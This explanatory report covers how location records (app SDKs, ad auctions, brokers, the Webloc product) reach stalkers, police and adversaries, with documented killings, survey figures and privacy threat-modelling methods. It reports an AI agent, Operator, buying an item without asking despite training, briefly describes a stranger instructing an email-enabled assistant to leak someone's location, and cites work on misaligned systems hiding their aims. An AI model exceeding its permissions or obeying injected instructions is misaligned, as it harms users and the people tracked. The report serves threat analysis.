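# How AI systems could misuse personal location and tracking data to harm individuals: threat models and required access

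## What records show where a person is, and who can get them?

Location data are records that show or imply where a person or their device was at a given time. Phones produce most of them, and cars, roadside cameras, photographs and public registers add more. Companies gather these records to sell advertising, run networks or help people find lost keys, and police use them to solve crimes. Anyone who wants to follow, threaten or hurt a particular person can use them too, and an AI system can do much of the tedious work of reading long lists of coordinates and matching them against other information about the target.

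An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, code or email. Most people use such models through a developer's own service, where the developer can refuse requests and watch for abuse. The developer loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it themselves. Misuse is harm that a person or organisation does on purpose with an AI system. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not want. In both cases, the system can use only the location records it can reach, so much of the risk depends on which records exist and who holds them.

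### The main kinds of record

| Record | How precise | How fresh | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software embedded in apps | A few metres with GPS, tens of metres from nearby Wi-Fi | Seconds to hours, while the app has permission | The app's publisher, the maker of the embedded software, data brokers |
| Advertising auctions | Anything from GPS coordinates to the right city; many entries are wrong | Under a second at the auction, hours by the time a vendor displays it | Ad exchanges, bidders, data brokers |
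| Mobile-operator records | Hundreds of metres in a city, kilometres in the country | More or less continuous while the phone is on | The operator |
| Licence-plate cameras | The exact spot, but only where a camera stands | Seconds to minutes | Police forces and private camera companies |
| Connected cars | A few metres | Live, or the last parking place | The carmaker and its partners, and anyone logged in to the owner's app |
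| Bluetooth trackers | Metres to tens of metres | Minutes in a crowd, hours or longer in an empty place | The tracker's owner |
| Photos | A few metres, if the file carries coordinates | The moment of the shot | Whoever has the file |
| Address records | The exact home | Often months or years old | Public offices and people-search brokers |

Apps are the richest source of location records. Their publishers build in packages of other companies' software, called software development kits (SDKs), to add a function, measure an audience, show ads or earn money from user data. Christl, Perry and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering Webloc*, a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, that an SDK can potentially read whatever its host app can read. That may include nearby Wi-Fi points, Bluetooth devices and the sensor that registers how someone is holding the phone. One company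 that sold to the US military through another firm claimed to collect data from 40 million phones through SDKs in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer and family-safety apps. Few users know the software is there, and Privacy International's *Mobile App Monetisation*, an older case study, calls the tracking covert.

Apple has since made apps ask before they track people, and Google has tightened Android's permissions, though much less. Both changes cut the supply of precise coordinates. Collectors responded by concentrating on apps that need location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps.

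A mobile operator needs no app or permission to locate a phone. It must track which mast serves each phone to deliver calls, so it builds up a coarse record of every customer's movements, usually linked to a name and billing address.

Vehicles also generate location records. A plate camera photographs a passing car, and software reads the number and stores it with the time and place. By 2013 private companies in the United States had collected more than a billion such scans, and the American Civil Liberties Union found that the vast majority of scans recorded innocent people's vehicles. Electronic toll tags add a record at each toll point, and some authorities have installed tag readers well away from any toll. Newer cars also have a satellite receiver and a mobile connection, which they use to report their location to the carmaker and often to an app on the owner's phone, so two people who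 share a car may be able to track each other.

Bluetooth trackers, the small tags people attach to keys and luggage, have no satellite receiver. Passing phones pick up the tag's signal and relay their own position. Apple and Google encrypt these reports so that only the tag's owner can read them, so the companies are a poor source for anyone else. The danger is that an owner can hide a tag in someone else's bag and track them. Phone cameras can also write their coordinates into image files. Large social networks generally remove these coordinates on upload, but the scenery may still reveal where the photo was taken.

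The oldest records are addresses, which appear in property deeds, court files and, in some places, voter rolls. Data brokers collect and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with. Some, called people-search brokers, sell home addresses and similar details about named individuals, and in the United States a buyer often needs only to pay a small fee. The addresses may be out of date, but people rarely move and most sleep at home. A two-year-old address linked to a name may therefore be more useful to someone who means harm than yesterday's coordinates for an unnamed phone.

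### From a phone to an analyst's map

Advertising records usually carry an advertising ID instead of a name. A phone gives this ID to apps and advertisers, and a company can use it to join the phone's records together. These IDs, which the industry long called anonymous, "offer no anonymity in the marketplace" because many businesses routinely link them to names, addresses and phone numbers, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (quoted by Christl and colleagues). Even without such a link, a person's trail of places can identify them.

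Much of this data comes from real-time bidding, the automatic auction that decides which ad appears on a screen, for example when a commuter opens a weather app on the way to work.

1. The app has a space for an ad, and it sends an ad exchange a request. The request typically contains the phone's advertising ID, the time, a location, the name of the app, and the phone's model and language. It may add the user's age, gender and interests.
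2. The exchange passes these details to dozens or hundreds of marketing firms so that they can decide what to bid. In less than a second one firm wins and its ad appears. The losing firms have received the details too, and no security measure prevents them from keeping a copy.
3. One recipient is a data broker, or sells to one. The broker files the record under the advertising ID, next to yesterday's record from a game and last week's from a dating app. A single record is a dot on a map. A few hundred of them show where the phone spends its nights and its working days.
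4. The broker sells the collection to a surveillance vendor, sometimes through another company. The vendor can also bid in the auctions itself and do without the broker.
5. The vendor loads the records into a searchable map. Its customer, a police analyst for instance, can look up which phones were at a certain place at a certain time, and then where one of them went next.

Christl and colleagues estimate that data about the average European is broadcast a few hundred times a day to an unknown number of recipients. One broker claimed to cover more than a billion devices, and its auction data reached US federal agencies through defence contractors.

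Each stage of this route has documented examples. Venntel, a subsidiary of the American broker Gravy Analytics, sold phone locations to several US agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal government document, obtained by the news site 404 Media, which shows that CBP tracked phones with data from the online advertising industry. *Alleged spy firm won ad auctions for Starlink users in 105 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports an alleged example of a vendor that bids for itself. In one security firm's data, a bidder took 12.9% of the ads shown to users of the satellite internet service Starlink, against a baseline of 2.6%. Six sources told Reuters that the bidder was Discover-Tech, an alleged surveillance company. The gap suggests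 a special interest in those users, though an ordinary advertiser could have one as well.

The advertising industry admits that much of its location data is wrong. Christl and colleagues argue that this does not matter for targeted surveillance, even if 90% of the data is flawed, as long as the dataset includes the target's identifier. That seems right for a customer who wants to track one phone and can wait for accurate records to accumulate. But the errors put other people at risk, because someone who acts on a single bad record may go to the wrong person's home.

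### Webloc

The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced Webloc, a product for the customer at the end of this chain, in 2020. Since Cobwebs merged with the American firm Penlink in 2023, Penlink has sold Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a platform for searching social media and the web. According to documents that Christl and colleagues gathered, Webloc gives access to records from up to 500 million mobile devices worldwide, going back up to three years. One example screen shows a man in Abu Dhabi with 141 apps on his phone, some of which had supplied 81 GPS positions over the previous five days. Another shows a person's route from Germany through Austria to Hungary.

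These capability figures come from vendor and contract documents, and they are getting old. The figure of 500 million devices comes from a proposal that a Mexican reseller wrote for El Salvador's police in February 2021, and it counts devices that appeared at least once in a month. The figure of three years of history comes from a 2023 document connected with a US law enforcement contract. The 2021 documents describe updates every four to 24 hours. Bloomberg reporters have since seen company documents that describe 12 months of history and hourly updates, according to a passage quoted in *Another Way Police Are Locating People from Their Smartphones* (Schneier, 2026). Penlink may have shortened the history and made updates more frequent, or it may offer different customers different things. Citizen Lab could not assess the product's present coverage or accuracy.

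Citizen Lab also could not establish where Penlink gets Webloc's data now. In 2021 the records included the names of Wi-Fi networks, which SDKs can collect but ad auctions do not carry. They also included advertising categories such as "luxury goods", which often come from auctions. There is good evidence that the trade as a whole gets data from auctions, but this is not proven for Webloc. Penlink told Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers, with no ages, genders or interests, but the researchers could not verify this.

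The evidence about who buys Webloc is firmer, because much of it rests on contracts and official statements. Christl and colleagues confirm these customers, some of whose contracts have since ended:

- **US federal agencies:** ICE, the Office of Naval Intelligence, the Army Space and Missile Defense Command, and the police of the Bureau of Indian Affairs.
- **US state and local agencies:** West Virginia's Department of Homeland Security, the Texas Department of Public Safety, police in Los Angeles, Dallas, Baltimore County, Tucson, Durham and Elk Grove, the Pinal County sheriff in Arizona, and the district attorneys of Queens and the Bronx.
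- **Other countries:** Hungary's domestic intelligence service, since at least 2022, and El Salvador's national police, who bought it for 2021.

The list of known customers has grown since April. Mackay (2026), in *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System*, adds Austria's Interior Ministry as a confirmed customer and notes that Bloomberg identified others in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Bloomberg relied on Penlink documents and seven current and former employees who spoke anonymously. It named Germany's Federal Police, but the German Interior Ministry would not say whether they use the product, according to Meineck (2026), in *Bundespolizei soll Online-Werbung für Überwachung nutzen*.

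An internal report by Tucson's police describes how officers investigating a run of cigarette thefts looked for phones that had been near the scenes, and found an apartment address to which the phones returned after each crime. Uren (2026), in *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation*, accepts that this is valuable police work but objects to how freely the capability is sold. ICE agreed to pay up to $2.3 million for a year of Tangles and Webloc, but the Pinal County sheriff paid only around $90,000 for both products in 2022 and 2023. The lower price is still too high for most jealous ex-partners, but well within the means of a company or a small government.

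### Sale, legal demand and theft

Sale is one of the three main ways location data leave their holders. A buyer needs money and a willing seller, who decides how much to ask about the buyer's purpose. Some sellers supply private groups as well as governments. In 2023 Cobwebs announced that it would provide Tangles, though not Webloc as far as anyone has reported, to a private American group that says it hunts paedophiles and that also tracks sex workers. Uren says a foreign intelligence service could acquire the same phone data that American police buy, which is one reason he welcomes Virginia's April 2026 ban on selling customers' precise location.

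A legal demand is a subpoena, court order or warrant that compels the holder of records to hand them over. It generally requires a case, and often a judge's approval. Since 2018 American police have needed a warrant to get a suspect's past movements from a mobile operator, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on data that police buy. *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (Tau and Richer, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) bought access to Webloc and ran more than 300 searches in it without a warrant. In a case of suspected arson at a defence contractor's site, a prosecutor and a judge expressed concern about the Webloc data. Two members of Congress whose offices the agency had briefed said that it then had to obtain a court order for bulk cell-tower records. The ATF dropped Webloc in June 2026, but the FBI and the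 Department of Homeland Security still buy commercial location data.

Like police, an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to get toll and other vehicle records through a legal demand, because American courts have granted access to them in civil as well as criminal cases. Records that normally require a court order can also be sold. AT&T and Verizon sold access to their customers' locations, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the telecoms regulator that had fined them, according to an article in Techdirt's *location data* archive.

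Someone who steals location records needs neither a seller's approval nor a court order. In early January 2025, a hacker posted data stolen from Gravy Analytics on a Russian cybercrime forum. The files contained millions of location coordinates and the names of thousands of apps. The list of apps suggested that the data came from advertising auctions rather than from Gravy's own code inside the apps, so many of the publishers may not have known that Gravy was getting their users' locations. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had accused Gravy and Venntel of knowingly selling people's locations without consent, including visits connected with medical care, religion and politics.

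A buyer of Webloc signs a contract, and an agency that uses it may later have to report its number of searches to legislators, as the ATF did. Someone with a copy of a stolen location file has no contract to follow and no one to report to, and can analyse the file with an open-weight model on their own computer, where no developer would see the request. The coordinates become outdated, but those that mark a person's home stay useful until that person moves.

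## What harm has been done to people through their location data?

Stalkers and killers were buying people's addresses long before anyone could ask a chatbot for them. Location data make four kinds of harm possible, grouped here by what the data let someone do.

| Harm | What the offender does | Least data that will do | How old the data can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Goes to a home or workplace | One correct address | Years, if the person has not moved |
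| Predicting where someone will be | Waits on a route, or arrives when the person is there | Several records with times, or knowledge of a routine | Weeks or months, while the routine lasts |
| Exposing a sensitive visit | Reveals a visit to a clinic or a place of worship, or exploits it without telling anyone | One record at the place, with a name or an advertising ID | Any age |
| Threatening exposure | Frightens or extorts the person | The same records, or a believable claim to have them | Any age |

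A single case can involve several of these. The man who killed Amy Boyer in 1999 needed her work address and some idea of when she would leave the building.

### Reaching a person

On 15 October 1999, a man who had been stalking Boyer, a 20-year-old who lived in New Hampshire, drove to her workplace and shot her dead as she left, then shot himself. He had spent part of that summer ordering information about her from an online broker. Neither side disputed the facts in the lawsuit that followed, and the New Hampshire Supreme Court listed each of his orders in *Remsburg* (2003).

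He paid the broker $20 for Boyer's date of birth, $45 for her Social Security number, $30 for a search for her home address, and $109 for her work address. He already had the home address and had given it to the broker. The broker failed to find the work address at first and refunded one payment, so he spent $204 in total. To fill his second order for the work address, a subcontractor telephoned Boyer, lied about her own identity, and got Boyer to reveal where she worked. He killed Boyer there five weeks later.

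It is hard to say how much the broker contributed to the killing. *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and 'Publicly Available Information' Carve-Outs* (Sherman, 2023) notes that some observers thought the Social Security number irrelevant, because the killer could already have gone to her home. That argument is fair for the number but much weaker for her work address, which he tried repeatedly to get and then used. The court held that a broker owes reasonable care to the person whose details it sells, because stalking is a foreseeable result. It was answering questions of law for a federal court, so it did not decide whether this broker had been careless.

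The evidence about brokers is less complete for the attacks on Minnesota legislators. In the early hours of 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter, posing as a police officer, shot State Senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette at their home. Both survived. He then drove to the homes of two other legislators, one of whom was away on holiday. Later he killed Melissa Hortman, a former Speaker of the state House, and her husband Mark at their home.

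Vance Boelter, who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman, pleaded guilty to all six federal charges on 11 June 2026. He admitted planning the murders months in advance, recording his targets' addresses and buying a GPS device (Nesterak and Coolican, *Vance Boelter changes plea to guilty in Minn*, 2026). He used GPS navigation and the internet to plan and carry out the attacks, according to the Justice Department's *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*. In July a federal judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years (Associated Press, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life*, 2026).

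The plea does not establish where he got the addresses. Officers found notebooks in his car with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, and Hortman's home address beside her name. One notebook listed 11 people-search sites. Experts told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that investigators had never recovered such strong evidence tying a data broker to the murder of a public official. One of them, whose firm sells digital protection to executives, called the evidence "overwhelming".

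That seems too strong. The FBI's affidavit did not say whether Boelter had used any of the sites, as Dodds points out in *How mainstream online tools are exposing Americans to organized crime, stalkers*. Many Minnesota legislators also choose to make their home addresses public, according to the Star Tribune. Boelter was clearly interested in people-search brokers, but nobody has shown that one supplied Hortman's address.

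Few stalking victims have even this much evidence. Dodds interviewed "Julia" (an alias), whose new partner had a stalker. The stalker found a phone number for Julia's family, threatened her relatives, walked past Julia's house and drove a nail into her car tyre. She told Julia, "I found your info online." When Julia paid a small fee to look herself up, she found her past addresses, her roommates and her closest friends. Another woman, Jessica Tunon, moved several times during 13 years of stalking and believes that her stalker, an estate agent, kept finding her through data brokers. Both accounts are plausible, but neither woman could see what her stalker had bought.

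### Predicting where someone will be

An attacker with only an address knows where to go but not whether anyone will be home. The Minnesota legislator escaped an armed visitor because they were away on holiday. Timestamped location records or a description of someone's routine can show when that person is likely to be home.

In 2020 a lawyer disguised as a delivery driver killed Daniel Anderl, the 20-year-old son of the federal judge Esther Salas, and critically injured her husband at the family's home in New Jersey. In a statement that Dodds quotes, Salas said that the attacker had compiled "a complete dossier" about the family from data brokers, including where they lived and how she travelled to work. He later killed himself, so no criminal trial tested her account. If Salas is right, he also had the information to attack her on her way to work.

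The fullest official statement about prediction concerns soldiers. On 28 May 2026, fourteen members of Congress from both parties wrote to the US Department of Defense about the sale of phone locations (Senator Wyden's office, 2026). They were concerned that an enemy could use the data to learn the "pattern of life", meaning where and when people gather, and aim missiles, drones or roadside bombs accordingly.

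The letter cites two demonstrations:

- **Syria, 2016:** A government contractor showed senior officers that it could follow phones from American special-operations bases to an abandoned cement factory, reportedly a staging area at the time.
- **Germany, 2024:** Journalists obtained a free sample from an American broker, with 3 billion data points from 11 million devices. They looked at no fewer than 11 military sites, found 12,313 devices that had apparently spent time there or close by, and could follow people off the bases too.

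Congress asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, whether it had any reports of adversaries using commercial location data against its personnel during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war with Iran. Central Command replied in April that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting such data "to target or surveil" its personnel. It also acknowledged that the advertising ID was still active on government-issued phones, and that personnel could carry their own phones with limits on location features.

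The members of Congress took this as confirmation that adversaries are using the data to target troops in a war zone. Central Command confirmed only that it had received reports of a threat, which might concern surveillance alone, and it has given Congress no further details. Neither the letter nor the reply mentions an attack or a casualty that resulted from location data. Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026) claims in its full headline that enemies use the data to kill American troops, but neither document supports that. The Pentagon has acknowledged the threat, and the German sample shows that the data would be good enough to target troops, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has died as a result.

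### Sensitive visits and threats of exposure

Someone can exploit a sensitive visit without learning who made it. According to Techdirt, Senator Ron Wyden disclosed in February 2024 that right-wing activists had bought location data on visitors to abortion clinics and sent them misleading health messages. An advertiser needs only a phone's advertising ID to target it with such messages. The senator's disclosure is stronger evidence than a rumour, but it is not a court's finding. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Gravy Analytics and Venntel also concerned medical visits.

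In December 2026, The Star's *Your phone knows you're at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* reported that people were complaining on social media about data brokers who, they said, tracked their phones, guessed at their illnesses and sold the guesses to companies offering unproven treatments. They may well be right, but patients cannot easily tell whether they saw an advertisement for such a treatment because of their phone's location, a web search or chance.

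The evidence is thinnest for threats of exposure. In lawsuits under a New Jersey law named after Judge Salas's son, police officers allege that brokers kept selling their details after they should have stopped. One officer had helped to bring down an organised crime group. She alleges that the criminals hired a private investigator, who got her address from broker websites, and that they photographed her child's bedroom window at night. Another officer alleges that an online influencer's fans spread his details, and that he then received death threats and a visit from two armed, masked men. Courts have not established these facts. If the first account is true, the photographs were threatening because they showed that the criminals had found the officer's home.

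### How common stalking is, and who suffers most

Court files document killings, but someone who buys an address and then sits in a parked car outside it usually leaves no record, so surveys give a better idea of scale. The Bureau of Justice Statistics added questions about stalking to its national crime survey between July and December 2019, and asked people aged 16 or over about the previous 12 months. It counted repeated unwanted behaviour that caused fear or serious distress, or would have frightened a reasonable person. The Justice Department's *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022) reports the results.

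About 3.4 million people, or 1.3% of that population, were victims in a year. Some 2.7 million of them experienced stalking that involved technology, mostly unwanted calls, texts and online messages. These numbers are more relevant to location:

| What the stalker did | Victims in a year |
|---|---|
| Turned up at, or drove past, places where the victim was | 1,123,000 |
| Pestered friends or family for information, such as the victim's whereabouts | 955,000 |
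| Posted, or threatened to post, personal or unwanted information | 802,000 |
| Waited for the victim at home, work, school or elsewhere | 718,000 |
| Tracked the victim with an electronic device or app | 394,000 |

One victim may appear in several rows. Stalkers electronically tracked about one victim in nine, and more than twice as many victims had a stalker who asked around about them. The figure for posting and threats includes rumours and private photographs, so it does not measure threats about location alone.

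The survey asked about 12 kinds of behaviour but not about buying an address from a broker, so its figures cannot show how many stalkers use brokers. It also predates Apple's tracking tags, which went on sale in 2021. The figures do not show a steady rise in stalking before AI became widespread. The total rate fell from 1.5% in 2016 to 1.3% in 2019, largely because fewer people experienced stalking through technology alone.

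In a more recent survey, 22.5% of American women and 9.7% of men had experienced stalking at some point in their lives (Smith, Chen and colleagues, *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, 2025). The CDC, the US public health agency, collected answers from 15,609 adults between September 2023 and September 2024. It drew a random sample of addresses, randomly selected an adult in each household, and asked that person to fill in a web questionnaire or phone an interviewer. The survey counted behaviour as stalking only if the same person did it more than once and it involved either fear for someone's safety or a physical threat.

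Both surveys depend on what people will disclose. The CDC warns in its *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions* that its figures are probably too low, because victims may be ashamed, or may live with the offender and fear that he will see their answers. It also cautions against comparing the latest round with earlier ones, because the questions and method changed.

In the 2019 survey, women were more than twice as likely as men to be victims of stalking, at 1.8% against 0.8%. The rate was 3.8% for separated people, compared with 0.8% for married people, and 2.1% for people in households with incomes under $25,000. It was 3.3% among American Indians and Alaska Natives and 3.9% among people of two or more races, against 1.3% among white people. Sherman says that the harm falls mostly on women and LGBTQ people. The survey supports him on women, but its breakdown of victims does not cover sexual orientation.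 These are rates of stalking in general, so they show who is most exposed to someone with a motive to misuse location data but do not measure the misuse itself.

About two-thirds of stalking victims knew their stalker, and a quarter were stalked by a current or former partner. Such a stalker often already knows the victim's address, job and friends, so a data broker is most useful to him when she moves out to get away. He may then be able to find her through public records, because applying for a protection order creates a court file. Sherman cites a 2005 report that a county court in Pennsylvania was publishing online the names and addresses of people who had obtained protection orders, along with those of their children. EPIC (2024), a privacy campaign group, argues that survivors may avoid the courts because brokers trade in court records. This would harm survivors even if no stalker ever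 bought the records, though EPIC does not estimate how often it happens.

The evidence about judges, legislators and police officers consists of grave incidents and lawsuits, and includes no comparable survey. It shows that these officials' work gives strangers a motive to find them, but it cannot show whether they face more danger than, say, a woman who has just left a violent husband.

### Cheap data and a determined offender

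The data in these cases cost very little. Sherman found people-search records on sale for as little as 95 cents each. Researchers who bought information about American military personnel sometimes paid less than 25 cents a record. The records included home addresses and health data, according to Mithani, a reporter for the news site The 19th. Boyer's killer spent $204, and the journalists in Germany paid nothing for their sample.

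Sherman disputes the claim, made by brokers and some privacy lawyers, that a company adds no danger by collecting public records because anyone could already have looked them up. He says the old way took more effort and left traces. A person had to travel to a government office during opening hours, deal with an official and sometimes show identification or state a purpose. With a website, a stalker can search from home in minutes and may never have to explain why. Sherman's argument is the stronger one, and the companies' own sales pitch, that they save customers the work, tends to support it. But it shows only that brokers make searching easier, not how many attackers would have given up without them. A man prepared to plan for months might well have found the address some other way.

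In every killing, the offender had his own motive and carried out the attack himself. Boelter bought a realistic mask, made a fake police number plate and drove from house to house. Boyer's killer waited almost six weeks, from his first order to his last, for information he could not get alone. A chatbot that disclosed addresses would have saved these men a few dollars and some time, but they would still have had to carry out the attacks. Having to attack in person also limits how many people one attacker can reach and exposes him to arrest.

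Neither limit applies to the abortion-clinic messages. Those activists also needed a motive, but software delivered the messages, and nobody had to go near a clinic. Threatening or exposing thousands of people can take little more effort than threatening or exposing one.

### Harm to the wrong person

When Boyer's stalker first asked for her date of birth, the broker sent him the birth dates of several other women named Amy Boyer. There is no sign that those women were harmed, but the broker had given their information to a man who was planning a murder. He noticed the mistake and could narrow the search only because he already knew Boyer's home address. A buyer who relies on a broker for the address can't catch errors that way, and may go to the home of someone with the same name or of whoever moved in after the target left.

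Location trails can also lead an attacker to the wrong people. The 12,313 devices in Germany appeared at or near military sites, but some could belong to cleaners, contractors or people who live next to the sites. A phone at an abortion clinic may belong to a nurse or to a friend who drove a patient there. Anyone who selects targets by place will target such people too, and they may never find out why they received a threat or a message.

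Even a correct address can expose everyone who lives there to harm, not only the target. The gunman with a dossier on Judge Salas killed her son. Mark Hortman was killed alongside his wife, and Julia's stalker initially had a grudge against her partner.

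## How is an AI threat to a person modelled, and what access does it need?

A threat model sets out who could do what harm to whom, by what route, and with what abilities and access. Access means the data, tools, accounts, money and means of action that a person or an AI system can use. Engineers mostly write threat models for products they have not released, but the method also works on past crimes. In Amy Boyer's case, the actor was her stalker, his goal was to kill her, and his route was to buy her work address from a broker. He needed a little money, an internet connection, a car and a gun, but hardly any skill. The broker and its subcontractor were well placed to notice that something was wrong.

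Wuyts, a privacy researcher at KU Leuven, teaches threat modelling through four questions from Adam Shostack's 2014 book (Wuyts, 2020). A team asks what it is building, what could go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good enough job. Most older methods apply these questions to computer security. Microsoft's STRIDE lists six kinds of attack, including spoofing, where an attacker pretends to be someone else. According to *Themes in Privacy Threat Modeling*, Lockheed Martin's 2011 Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into a sequence of steps.

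Neither method helps much when a broker sells an address to a stalker, because nobody has broken into anything. Privacy threat modelling starts from the risk to people instead. MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, describes these people as an application's users, which is still too narrow because it leaves out people like Boyer, who never used the broker's website.

The Integrity Institute's *Location Misuse* comes closer, with a definition that covers any malicious use of location data to stalk, harass or harm. According to the institute, a platform cannot tell whether someone is looking at a location for a bad reason, so it should make misuse harder in general, for example by collecting less data, showing locations to fewer people, and letting users remove an address quickly. The institute also classifies victims as aware of the misuse. That fits Julia, whose stalker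 told her where the information came from, but the visitors to abortion clinics who received misleading health messages had no obvious way of knowing why they received them.

### LINDDUN and attack trees

The best-known method for modelling privacy threats is LINDDUN, which researchers at KU Leuven developed. An analyst draws a diagram of where data come from, where they go and who stores them, then checks each part for seven kinds of threat, whose initials form the name.

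| Threat | Meaning | Example with location data |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone joins separate records | A broker files a weather app's record and a dating app's record under one advertising ID |
| Identifying | Someone learns who an unnamed person is | The phone spends every night at an address that appears in a property register |
| Non-repudiation | A person can no longer deny something | A plate camera photographs her car outside a clinic |
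| Detecting | Someone deduces that a person takes part in something | A request for an ad reveals that the phone has a prayer app |
| Data disclosure | A company collects or shares more than it needs to | Firms that lose an ad auction still receive the coordinates |
| Unawareness | People do not know what happens to their data, or cannot control it | A commuter has no idea that the app contains another company's code |
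| Non-compliance | A company breaks the law or its own policy | A broker sells locations without the consent that the law requires |

Most companies consider only two privacy threats, disclosure and non-compliance, according to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*. For a person in danger, linking and identifying probably matter more, because they connect a point on a map to the person who lives there.

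The analyst can drop some threats. In a medical example from NIST, the American standards agency, a sample goes to a technician known for work on a particular disease. The delivery could link the sample to that disease, so the analyst keeps linking as a threat but drops the others, partly because the technician has to know whose sample it is and the person it came from has given informed consent. Neither reason applies to an advertising auction, because a firm that has lost the auction has no further use for the commuter's position, and the commuter has usually never heard of the firm.

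The diagram is the hard part with location data, because many of the systems are proprietary and researchers have mostly studied them one at a time. *SoK* (2026), a paper on the privacy of geolocation systems, tries to fill this gap with a general model. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, considers LINDDUN robust and mature but has found some drawbacks in using it. For harm to a particular person, the main drawback is that all seven threats concern data, so none covers what happens when someone with a grudge comes to the person's home.

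An attack tree does cover that, because it starts from what the attacker wants. The goal goes at the top, and below it go the things the attacker needs, each with the different ways of getting it. LINDDUN uses similar trees to trace the causes of each threat. Here is a small one for Boyer's murder:

- Goal: meet Boyer as she leaves work. This needs both a place and a time.
  - The place, by any one of these:
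    - the broker's first search, which failed
    - a phone call to Boyer under a false identity, which worked
    - following her from home, since he already had that address
  - The time, by any one of these:
    - knowledge of her routine
    - watching the building

The attacker needs both main branches, so a defender who blocks either one defeats this plan. Blocking a branch means blocking every method in it, because the attacker needs only one to work. If the subcontractor had refused to make the call, the killer could still have tried following his victim. That would have taken time and risked his being seen, so the refusal would have helped, but it would not have made the murder impossible.

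### What a model can do, tends to do and is allowed to do

Adding "with AI" to a tree like this does not explain what the AI changes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, analysed 321 documented privacy incidents and separated the risks AI had created from those it had made worse. The same test can apply to each branch. The phone call is an old trick that a voice model could perform more cheaply. A chatbot cannot watch the building unless it has access to a camera there.

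AI safety researchers break a threat into three conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists the conditions for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Harm to one person requires the same three conditions on a smaller scale.

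Capability is what a model can do, such as matching two accounts that belong to the same person. Propensity is how readily it does something it can do. For misuse, the relevant propensity is how readily the model complies with a harmful request, and for misalignment, it is how readily the model acts harmfully without being asked. The British government's AISI found in tests of 23 models that propensity also varies with the setting, so a model that refuses a request in one product may not refuse it in another.

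*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes between a deployed system's affordances and its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as a connection to an email server. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take through them. A system may be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish, and permission to publish is useless if the system cannot reach the site.

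This matters most for delegated access, the permission a user gives an AI agent to read or act through the user's own accounts and devices. Suppose a woman lets an assistant read the app in which her sister shares her location. If the assistant can read the app but cannot send messages, it can tell only the woman where her sister is. If it can also send email, a stranger who manages to give it instructions may be able to find out too. Because the risk can change while the model stays the same, Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, not only when a developer trains a new model.

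Training can change an AI system's propensity to take an action, but it doesn't remove the system's access, so the action is still possible if the training fails. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought it without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to ask first. It could not have done this without a means of payment. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions that its task needs, an old rule in computer security called least privilege. They acknowledge that this makes the system less useful, and that companies will be under pressure to give their systems more.

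### The chain that every scenario must complete

Apollo's later work states its conditions at the start. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) applies only to a system that a company has deployed for AI research, that is highly capable, and that is misaligned and inclined to hide it. Anyone who doubts the threat can say which condition they doubt. Five conditions do the same job for harm to a person through location data:

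1. Someone, or some AI system, has a reason to target the person.
2. They identify the person, by name or by something that serves as well, such as an advertising ID.
3. They locate the person, which may mean a home, a routine or a single visit.
4. They have a means of harm, from a gun to an email account.
5. Nobody stops them in time.

If any of the five fails, so does the attempt. The probability of harm is therefore a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

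P(harm) = P(reason) × P(identified | reason) × P(located | reason, identified) × P(means | reason, identified, located) × P(not stopped | all four)

The words after each bar are essential because they restrict each probability to attackers who completed the earlier steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each want to harm someone they know only by an online nickname. Of these, 400 work out the person's name and 300 find out where the person lives. If nobody can find the address without the name, all 300 are among the 400, so the probability for the third step, finding the address, is 300 out of 400, or 75%. Multiplying 40% by 75% gives the correct result, that 30% of the attackers have both the name and the address. Using 30% for the third step would give only 12%, or 120 attackers, and miss the other 180.

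Using the average stalker's chance of being stopped can also overestimate the danger. An attacker who places many orders with a broker is more likely to find the target but leaves more traces, so police may be more likely to stop him than the average stalker.

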